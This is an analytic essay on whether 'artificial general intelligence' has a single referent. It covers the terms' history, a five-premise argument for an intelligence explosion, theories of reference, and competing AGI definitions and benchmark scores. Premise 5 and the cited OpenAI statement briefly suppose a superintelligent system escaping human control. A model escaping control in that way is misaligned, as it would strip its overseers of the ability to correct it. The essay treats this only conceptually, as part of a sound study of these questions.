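# Does "artificial general intelligence" name one thing? Definitions, the phrase "however defined", and claims of unlimited capability

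## Where the terms come from and what the argument for unlimited intelligence says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad ability at roughly the human level, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Superintelligence means a machine far above that level. According to an influential argument, AGI will lead to superintelligence because machines with general intelligence will help build machines with more of it, which will build machines with still more, until people live alongside something they cannot control. People who make this argument treat general intelligence as a single quantity, like height, but often leave it undefined or write "however defined".

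Whether they are entitled to carry on depends partly on whether the term has a referent, meaning a thing, property or quantity in the world that it refers to. "The oldest tree in the park" refers to a particular tree, even if nobody has counted the rings and visitors disagree about which tree it is. But two visitors can point to different trees as "the best tree in the park" without either being mistaken, until somebody specifies what the tree should be best for (shade, climbing, fruit). The dispute about AGI is over which of these phrases "general intelligence" resembles.

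In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle benchmark supplied some of the evidence, said the model's scores do not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still places AGI in the future, estimating 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he thought it might take another five to ten years.

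### From the ultraintelligent machine to AGI

The argument for unlimited intelligence is older than the terms. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

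Good opens his paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning. Much of the paper is about the brain. He adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory about groups of neurons that work together, hoping it would help with the design. He thought the first machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural circuit, but he declined to guess about its successors, since ultraintelligent machines would design them on principles of their own. Later writers have mostly repeated the idea of the explosion without Good's condition, as a Gizmodo article on him notes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) but puts a full stop where Good had a comma and the condition.

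The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud was worried about an arms race between states with self-replicating factories and fully automated armies. He defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a human's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

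He also gave reasons why a machine that matched people would probably surpass them. It would not tire or lose concentration, it would have direct access to calculators and databases, and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling for each copy. Electronic components already passed signals about a million times faster than neurons. He is the first person known to have used the term, but he expected real systems to be only roughly humanlike and to become more capable than people without ever being equivalent to them.

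Gubrud's phrase did not spread. The term caught on after it was coined a second time, as Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his and later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalled that it lacked the pizazz of a name like "Artificial Life". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007 as the year he popularized the term. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only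 afterwards and described its use of the term as passing, which is a little unfair, since Gubrud did define what he meant.

The main competitor to "AGI" was "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term. Goertzel disliked it because the opposite of strong is weak, an odd word for the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He liked that "AGI" echoes the g factor, the statistical variable behind IQ tests. But he acknowledged that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and that outside some abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had by then collected more than seventy definitions of it. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term "AGI", had also proposed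 a formal definition that separates how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is, so that a system could score high on one and low on the other.

The standard definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The definition does not depend on how the machine works or whether it has experiences. It requires great breadth, but leaves open how much is "greatly", how many domains are "virtually all", and whose interest counts.

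Bostrom's term and Goertzel's are now sometimes used interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats superintelligence and AGI as synonyms and gives a definition close to Bostrom's, under which a machine that only equalled people would not be an AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they agree about what AGI means because they all use the same familiar word. They object to the disagreement being hidden, and don't think a concept is faulty just because it is contested. Scholars also argue over "privacy" and "fairness", often usefully.

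### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it has five premises.

1. General intelligence is one quantity, which different systems have in different amounts.
2. Machines can reach the human level of it.
3. More of it brings more ability to build machines that have it.
4. No limit on it lies near the human level.
5. A system with far more of it than humans have would escape their control.

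Premise 2 supplies a machine about as capable as the people who built it. By premise 3, that machine can help make a better one, which is better at making the next, and the cycle repeats until no further improvement is possible. By premise 4, that limit is well above human ability, so the cycle produces a machine far more capable than people. By premise 5, such a machine is dangerous. In premises 2 to 5, "it" refers to whatever premise 1 picks out. The argument holds only if "it" refers to the same thing each time, or if the argument can be rebuilt without the word.

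Good's own version has no premise 1. He compares a machine with people activity by activity and never says that the activities draw on anything in common. He also starts with a more capable machine. An ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, so he doesn't have to argue for the first turn of the cycle. Someone who starts with a human-level machine has to give a separate reason why it would speed up progress. Gubrud, reporting an idea of the writer Vernor Vinge, supposed that machines with human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning would work as engineers on their own improvement and come to outperform the human engineers.

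For premise 2, Gubrud relied on extrapolation, using the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match brains in processing power for the same money within a few decades. This argument covers only hardware, so reaching human-level intelligence would also require someone to find the right software. For premise 3, Yudkowsky restates Good's idea as a form of investment. A system uses its thinking to improve its ability to think, then uses the improved ability to improve itself further. Its growth depends on the size of the returns, which critics expect to shrink.

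Premise 4 is that the ceiling on capability is nowhere near human level, which does not imply that there is no ceiling. A machine could be vastly more capable than any person and still be close to the limit set by physics or by the problems themselves. Enthusiasts and alarmed critics alike go from claiming that the ceiling is high to claiming that there is none. Gubrud's description of the "technological singularity" as an acceleration of progress to "an essentially infinite pace" is an early example. A high ceiling is enough to support warnings of catastrophe, but not talk of unlimited intelligence.

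On premise 5, Good's proviso about docility suggests that he considered control an open question. OpenAI's leaders have now said something close to the premise. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 30 November 2026, warns that an AI vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned (has the aims its makers intended).

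### Take-off

The five premises do not include a timetable for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls this transition take-off, and he sorts take-offs by how much calendar time they take.

| Take-off | Duration | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing; they might not notice in time |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, but with little time to study the situation or build new institutions |
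| Slow | Decades or centuries | Adapt through ordinary politics, and try things out |

A take-off is timed from the point when AI reaches the human level, so seventy years of slow research before that point do not make it slow. Timing one requires saying when it began and when it ended, and both depend on the disputed terms. If Huang is right about GPT-6 Astra, the take-off had already begun by September 2026, whereas if Hassabis is right, it has not begun.

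### Three kinds of scale

Calling something a quantity can mean several things, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified in 1946 in a scheme that is still standard. Positions in a race form an *ordinal* scale. They show the order of the finishers but not the gaps between them, which may be a hundredth of a second between first and second and a minute between second and third.

Degrees Celsius form an *interval* scale, on which differences can be compared as well. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both are steps of 18. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero on both scales is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

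Length is measured on a *ratio* scale. Zero means no length, and a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whatever the unit.

People talking about machine intelligence use all three kinds of scale, often without noticing. "Smarter than us" needs only a ranking. "The gains are getting bigger every year" compares differences, which takes an interval scale. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Taken literally, that claim requires a ratio scale, with a zero point and a unit for intelligence, and Wang supplied neither. He may well have just meant "enormously smarter", in which case the number adds only emphasis.

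OpenAI's November proposal is harder to dismiss as a figure of speech, because it is meant as policy. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. For the thresholds, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten, on (geometric) average, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

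Perplexity is on a ratio scale, so 5 is half of 10, and anyone can check a figure by using the same text and the same way of counting words. But that does not put intelligence on a ratio scale. A model with half the perplexity is not necessarily twice as intelligent, and a regulator cannot work out from the arithmetic whether a fall from 10 to 9 matters as much as a fall from 3 to 2. A limit "relative to people" also needs a figure for people on the same scale, and OpenAI has proposed neither that figure nor a number for the limit.

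## How a term can have, or lack, a fixed referent

A word can have a definite referent long before anyone can define it. People used the word "water" for the same stuff long before chemists discovered that it is H2O. The same could be true of "intelligence", though it seems natural to insist on a definition because nobody can put a figure on human intelligence, as OpenAI's limit would require, without knowing what to measure.

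The lack of an agreed definition of AGI does not settle whether the term has a fixed referent. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, separate three complaints about the broader word "AI": people may apply it to different things from one sentence to the next, they may have no agreed criteria for what counts, or there may be no unified kind of technology behind the name. None of these implies the others. Legg and Hutter's seventy-odd definitions of intelligence are evidence that people disagree about criteria, but people also disagreed about the criteria for water while the word referred to a single substance.

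### How words get their referents

Some terms refer by description. "The tallest mountain on Earth" refers to whichever mountain fits, and surveyors can find out which one. Sometimes nothing fits the description. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that another planet, closer to the Sun, caused an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but there was no such planet. Most definitions of AGI are descriptions too, such as "a machine that can do almost any mental task a person can do". They work if they are exact enough to determine which machines fit.

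People can also fix a referent by stipulation. The metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, because an international conference adopted that definition in 1983. Two companies can likewise define AGI in a contract. A stipulation cannot be false, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine meeting it will also be good at building better machines, as the argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

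The philosophers Saul Kripke, in lectures he gave in 1970, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), described how a word can refer without a definition. Speakers point at samples, such as the liquid in a lake or a lump of yellow metal, and use the word for anything with the same underlying nature. Scientists later find out what that nature is, as they did when they discovered that gold is the element with 79 protons. Iron pyrites was never gold, even when miners mistook it for gold. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He argued that this liquid is not water, and was not water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart.

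Biological kinds rarely have a defining property as precise as gold's 79 protons. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that kinds such as species are clusters of properties. Members of a species share many features, but no single feature is essential. The features stay together because the animals interbreed, share ancestors and adapt to the same surroundings. Hybrids make the boundaries between species unclear. On Boyd's account, a cluster is a real kind because something holds its properties together, so properties that occur together by chance do not qualify. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies this idea to intelligence.

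### Human minds as the sample

Someone could use "general intelligence" the way people used "water" before they knew what it was made of. The term would refer to whatever in the human mind lets one person do algebra, cook dinner and persuade other people. A machine would have general intelligence only if it had the same thing inside it, regardless of its test scores.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin comes close to this view in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He imagines a huge look-up table with a suitable reply to anything a person might type. Its answers would be as good as a person's, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that people attribute intelligence to others when they have reason to think that the others are doing something similar to what they do themselves, and in a similar way. Judging intelligence from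 behaviour is like recognising fruit at a glance. It usually works, but people should look harder once they know that someone has been making convincing fakes.

This view is the most hopeful for anyone who wants "general intelligence" to name one thing, because people can disagree about the definition and still be talking about the same thing. But pointing at a person does not settle which of the person's features counts. A human mind is a primate's, runs on living tissue and develops among talking adults, and a language model shares some of its features and lacks others. Chemists found one structure that explains most of what water does, but nobody has found its counterpart for minds, and Maudlin himself says we don't understand how we do it. In the same discussion, another philosopher, Kenny Easwaran, doubts that one can simply assume humans have general intelligence. Alan Turing had an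 exact idea of a universal computing machine, but Easwaran is not convinced that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

Boyd's version is easier to test. Reynolds proposes measuring a system's abilities and then disturbing it by retesting after a day, three days and a week in fresh sessions, cutting the amount of text it can take in to a tenth, or switching off the databases it consults. In his hypothetical example, two systems both score 80 per cent at retrieving facts. Without their aids, one still scores 65 and the other drops to 20, so most of the second system's score depended on its aids. There would be a case for a real kind if abilities stayed together through such tests in many differently built systems, and the systems used other abilities to make up for damage to one. If each ability came and went independently, the term would name only a list of abilities.

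Even if machines have a stable cluster of abilities, the mechanisms that hold it together might be quite different from those in people. "General intelligence" would then cover two kinds.

### One name for several things

In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stone people called jade was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They look alike when polished, but jadeite is a compound of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a compound of calcium and magnesium. The word "jade" is ambiguous between them, at least for a mineralogist.

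Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, thinks AGI is in a similar position. He compares three well-known approaches. The first rates how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks, the second compares its mental profile with that of a well-educated adult, and the third measures how efficiently it learns new skills. In his view, these are three different quantities, not three estimates of one. The word "general" also has several meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight used in machine learning, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, and surprising people. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), such unstated differences cause much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived.

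Different measurements can still concern one thing. A forester can estimate a tree's age from its rings or from its girth, and the two estimates roughly agree because age affects both. The case for ambiguity therefore depends on whether the measures of AGI rank systems differently. Both measures may reflect one quantity if a system that learns new skills unusually fast also tends to lead on breadth of performance. But if the leaders on one measure often trail on the other, Aguilera Briones is right that the term is ambiguous.

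### A blurred boundary

"Heap" is a vague term, with clear cases, clear non-cases and a blurred boundary between them, all on something like a single scale. This leads to an ancient puzzle. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then removing grains one at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the puzzle, but people can use the word without solving it.

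Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, make the best case that AGI is vague in this harmless way. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, they say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't, despite its superhuman arithmetic. In the university's account, Erika Johnson explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say current language models reach the first two and, since few people reach the third, conclude that AGI has arrived.

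They are right that a blurred boundary is not a defect. Most words have one, including "bald", "adult" and "fever". But their argument has a different problem. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that they start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can, and later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Their reason is that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. That may be so, but whether moving about counts is a question about which tasks belong on the list, and a more precise threshold can't answer it. The answer can change which of two systems ranks higher.

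### What "human-level" leaves out

A man of 1.75 metres is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. "Tall" is relative to a comparison group, which speakers usually leave unsaid because everyone can guess it. Sometimes a term is relative to something and nobody knows it. Einstein showed in 1905 that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. Until then, physicists had assumed that the answer was the same for every observer.

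According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), "human-level intelligence" has gaps of this sort. There is no standard task distribution (a set of tasks with a weight on each), no agreed way of combining abilities, and no fixed budget of time and computing power. Aguilera Briones also asks which humans to compare with. The correct ranking of two systems can depend on the weights chosen. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in housework, while B scores 60 in both. If the two count equally, A leads by 65 to 60. If housework counts for three quarters, B leads by 60 to 52.5.

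Whether a claim about human-level AI is true can depend on the speaker's choice of tasks, weights and budget, but once speakers state these, the claim is as true or false as any other. So if "AGI" is merely relative, Jensen Huang and Demis Hassabis should be able to end their disagreement about whether it has arrived by stating their choices. They would still have things to find out about the machines, but they would no longer disagree about what the word means.

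### When the choice is the dispute

They might still argue about which tasks should count. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, with art and democracy among his examples. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. They rank the concept's several parts differently, and neither wants to give up the word because calling a country democratic also praises it.

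Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, give the fullest argument for treating AGI this way. They say intelligence is a "thick" concept, like health, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Every definition of AGI therefore includes a decision about what is worth having. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which ranks other work lower. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas a framework from Google DeepMind leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. That framework starts as a neutral common language for comparing models, yet it also argues for including tasks that people value for non-economic reasons. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues for making such choices openly and letting the people affected take part, rather than for removing values from the definitions.

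They make a good case that values enter into the choice of a definition, but it doesn't follow that values decide everything afterwards. People who disagree about what health is can still agree that smoking damages it, and a company that cares only about paid work can be wrong about how much of it a machine can do. AGI also doesn't fit Gallie's description perfectly. He required the rivals to share an exemplar whose achievement they all claim to continue, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Given this partial fit, Aguilera Briones predicts only that better evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that prediction, but it would look much the same if people had simply failed to state which tasks they meant. The disputants would have to state their tasks before anyone could tell which explanation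 is right. If the dispute then stopped, AGI was a relative term, and if they began to argue about whose tasks matter, it was a contested one.

### The comparison with phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought escaped from wood or metal as it burned. This accounted for a log shrinking to ash, but metals gain weight when they burn. In the 1770s and 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things combine with oxygen from the air. Phlogiston did not exist, although the burning it was meant to explain was real.

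Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks general intelligence is like phlogiston. In a post of October 2025, which 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) reproduces, she calls it an outmoded concept that refers to nothing real, and says that a richer scientific frame does better at any explanatory work it once did. Her abstract for a Santa Fe Institute seminar urges scientists to help remove the concept from research and policy. She would rather have people ask which "cluster of intelligent capabilities" humanity and the planet need and don't yet have. As an attendee recalls in *75 Years of the Turing Test*, she told a meeting at the Royal Society that we should ask what exactly a machine does instead of whether it is intelligent. (The cluster she has in mind is one that people choose for its usefulness. Boyd's clusters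 have to hold together by themselves.)

Vallor's argument is about explanation, so pointing to the impressive things people and machines can do does not answer it. Suppose psychologists had a complete account of memory, perception, planning and other abilities, and could use it to predict how well someone would do at any new task. If adding general intelligence to the account improved none of the predictions, we would have no more reason to believe in it than in phlogiston, now that we can explain fire with oxygen. Evidence against Vallor would be a single variable that predicts success across unfamiliar tasks better than the separate abilities do.

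The AI researcher Yann LeCun has reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he says that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence only appears general. Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect" and replied that brains are extremely general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* recounts that Hassabis also accused such critics of mistaking general intelligence for universal intelligence. His reply is a fair answer to LeCun, since a mind can have great range without being able to do everything. It doesn't answer Vallor, who can accept that brains have this range and still deny that one thing produces it.

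In a stronger reply, the 4gravitons blogger grants that general intelligence makes little sense as a scientific goal but thinks AGI makes sense as a product, like a word processor. Word processing is not a natural kind, and people still do some of it by hand, yet everyone knows what a word processor is and what it did to typing pools. AGI in this sense would be a technology that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them. Vallor's argument doesn't rule out such a machine, but it does count against premise 1 of the argument for unlimited intelligence, that there is one quantity which systems have in different amounts. The blogger accepts this and warns that nobody can extrapolate general intelligence to just any future machine, including a superintelligent one.

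### How temperature got its scale

Defenders of premise 1 can answer that temperature once looked just as unpromising. People judged heat by touch, but the same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in hot water. Thermometers helped only partly. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree slightly in between, because the two liquids expand differently, and nobody could say which was right. The everyday notion also confused temperature with the amount of heat, which the chemist Joseph Black distinguished in the eighteenth century. A bath of warm water is cooler than a cup of boiling tea but can give off far more heat.

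Between 1848 and 1854 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, freed temperature from any particular liquid. He used the theory of an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat *Q*₁ at a high temperature *T*₁ and gives off heat *Q*₂ at a lower temperature *T*₂. He defined the ratio of the two temperatures by

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂.

If the engine takes in 400 joules at one temperature and gives off 300 at another, the first temperature is four thirds of the second. This gives a ratio scale, on which "twice as hot" has an exact meaning.

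A notion can start out loose, or even ambiguous, and become a well-defined quantity. But temperature had the advantage that bodies already had a single order from hotter to colder before Thomson began. Heat flows by itself from hotter bodies to colder ones, and never from A to B to C and back to A. The two thermometers disagreed about how large the differences in temperature were, but they agreed about which body was hotter. For intelligence to become a quantity in the same way, it would need a comparable order among minds, on which different tests agree, and then a theory that explains that order.

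### When "more intelligent" means something

The argument for an intelligence explosion relies far more on the comparison "more intelligent" than on any exact threshold. If "AGI" is only vague, we can still make that comparison, just as we can say which of two heaps is bigger without knowing where heaps begin. We could say that each generation of machines was more intelligent than the last without agreeing on when the first AGI appeared, so the vagueness would obscure only the starting date of a take-off and not the growth that followed.

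When a term is ambiguous, a comparison that depends on it can't be settled until somebody chooses a meaning. Jadeite is harder to scratch and nephrite is harder to break, so "the stronger jade" could be either. Similarly, if one machine performs better than its rival but learns more slowly, either could be "the more intelligent machine".

How much a relative term leaves unsettled depends on what is unspecified. The comparison group for "tall" affects who counts as tall but not who is taller. Similarly, changing the standard for "human-level" from the average adult to a Nobel laureate raises the threshold without changing how machines rank. Task weights can reverse the ranking, as they did with mathematics and housework, just as an observer's motion can reverse the time order of two events that are far enough apart. Until someone picks the weights, "more intelligent" has no settled meaning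 for systems whose strengths differ.

The exception is when one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some. It then ranks higher whatever positive weights anyone chooses. This relation, called dominance, lets people compare the two systems without first settling the definition. Physics has a similar exception, since all observers agree on the order of two events if a signal could have travelled from one to the other. Dominance is hard to achieve for machines whose abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability.

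When a concept is contested, each party can still compare machines by its own meaning, but the others reject that comparison. If Vallor is right, machines can't be compared by general intelligence because there is no such thing, though one machine can still do more jobs than another. Anyone who wants to keep the five premises without relying on dominance therefore has to choose one meaning and keep to it, because a machine can have more of what helps it design its successor (premise 3) without having more of what would let it escape control (premise 5).

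## Rival definitions of AGI and the verdicts they give on the same systems

Most published definitions of AGI belong to four families, based on breadth of performance, mental profile, learning efficiency, or paid work. Legg and Hutter's formal measure, which doesn't refer to people, falls outside all four. The same machine can be an AGI under one definition but not another, and definitions in all four families leave choices to the person applying them.

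### Breadth and performance

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by eight Google DeepMind researchers, reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
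| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

*Levels of AGI* rates a general system at the highest level it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. The rating doesn't depend on how the system does the tasks or whether anyone has put it to work. According to the paper, "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. It rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging as of September 2023, because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) still placed GPT-4.5 at the Emerging level.

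The "skilled adults" standard is demanding because the percentiles cover only people who have the skill in question. A machine that translates Finnish into Korean must match the median person who can do that. If the list of test tasks includes enough specialised ones, no human is a Competent general intelligence, since nobody has most of the skills. If it includes only things nearly all adults do, such as summarising a letter or planning a journey, roughly half the population qualifies. Morris and colleagues don't supply the list. They also don't say how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out in 2024. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was "an active area of research".

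The rule about "most" tasks can also produce odd rankings. Suppose there are 100 tasks. One machine outperforms 99 per cent of skilled people on 45 of them and performs like a beginner on the other 55. A second machine matches the median skilled person on 55 and can't do the rest at all. The first is rated Emerging and the second Competent, although many buyers would prefer the first.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further complaint, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general. They grade generality in five levels, by how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This allows for partial breadth, but someone still has to decide what counts as one kind of task.

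### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a person as its standard instead of a list of jobs. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. The paper takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

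| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
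| Storing long-term memories | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

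GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven abilities and equalled it on the other three, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's score of 57 depends on the weights. If knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning counted for 20 points each and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20, GPT-5 would score 79. If those four shared 20 points and the other six shared 80, it would score 46. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

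The method of averaging matters even more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one ability can make up for having none of another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from something like amnesia. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. Both models score 0 by that method, although the arithmetic mean puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI. The verdict that GPT-5 was not an AGI is more secure, because both methods give 100 only for full marks on all ten abilities.

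Many people with degrees would score below 100, though, because Hendrycks and colleagues set it at the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested. They leave out physical skills, and their examples are in English. People grade the answers by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. As of August 2026, the site where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the definition gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

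A test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine, and Aguilera Briones points out that a long record of testing humans does not settle whether it does. A person who repeats a long list of words has to hold it in mind, while a language model can have the whole list in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly worry that developers use very long inputs to make up for the models' inability to store new memories, which makes the models look more capable than they are until a job takes days or weeks.

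They also separate AGI from other kinds of AI that might have larger consequences. One is an AI that can do all of AI research without people and produce markedly more advanced systems. They say these other kinds could arrive before or after AGI. If so, a machine that scores well below 100 could start the feedback loop in the argument for an intelligence explosion, and one that scores 100 might not.

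### Learning something new

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks definitions based on performance measure the wrong thing, since a developer can make a system perform well at a task by training it on enough examples. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests based on this idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, according to Aguilera Briones.

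ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-3, a successor benchmark made up of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Before launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken, counting only people who completed it.

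The meaning of "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource one counts. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, and in one set of runs GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. But people were far cheaper. The foundation paid them roughly $12.78 per game attempted, so the $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts. The energy a brain uses in one attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. None of these figures includes what Astra had already learned in training, an advantage the foundation tries to limit by building the games from basic knowledge that every player can be expected to have.

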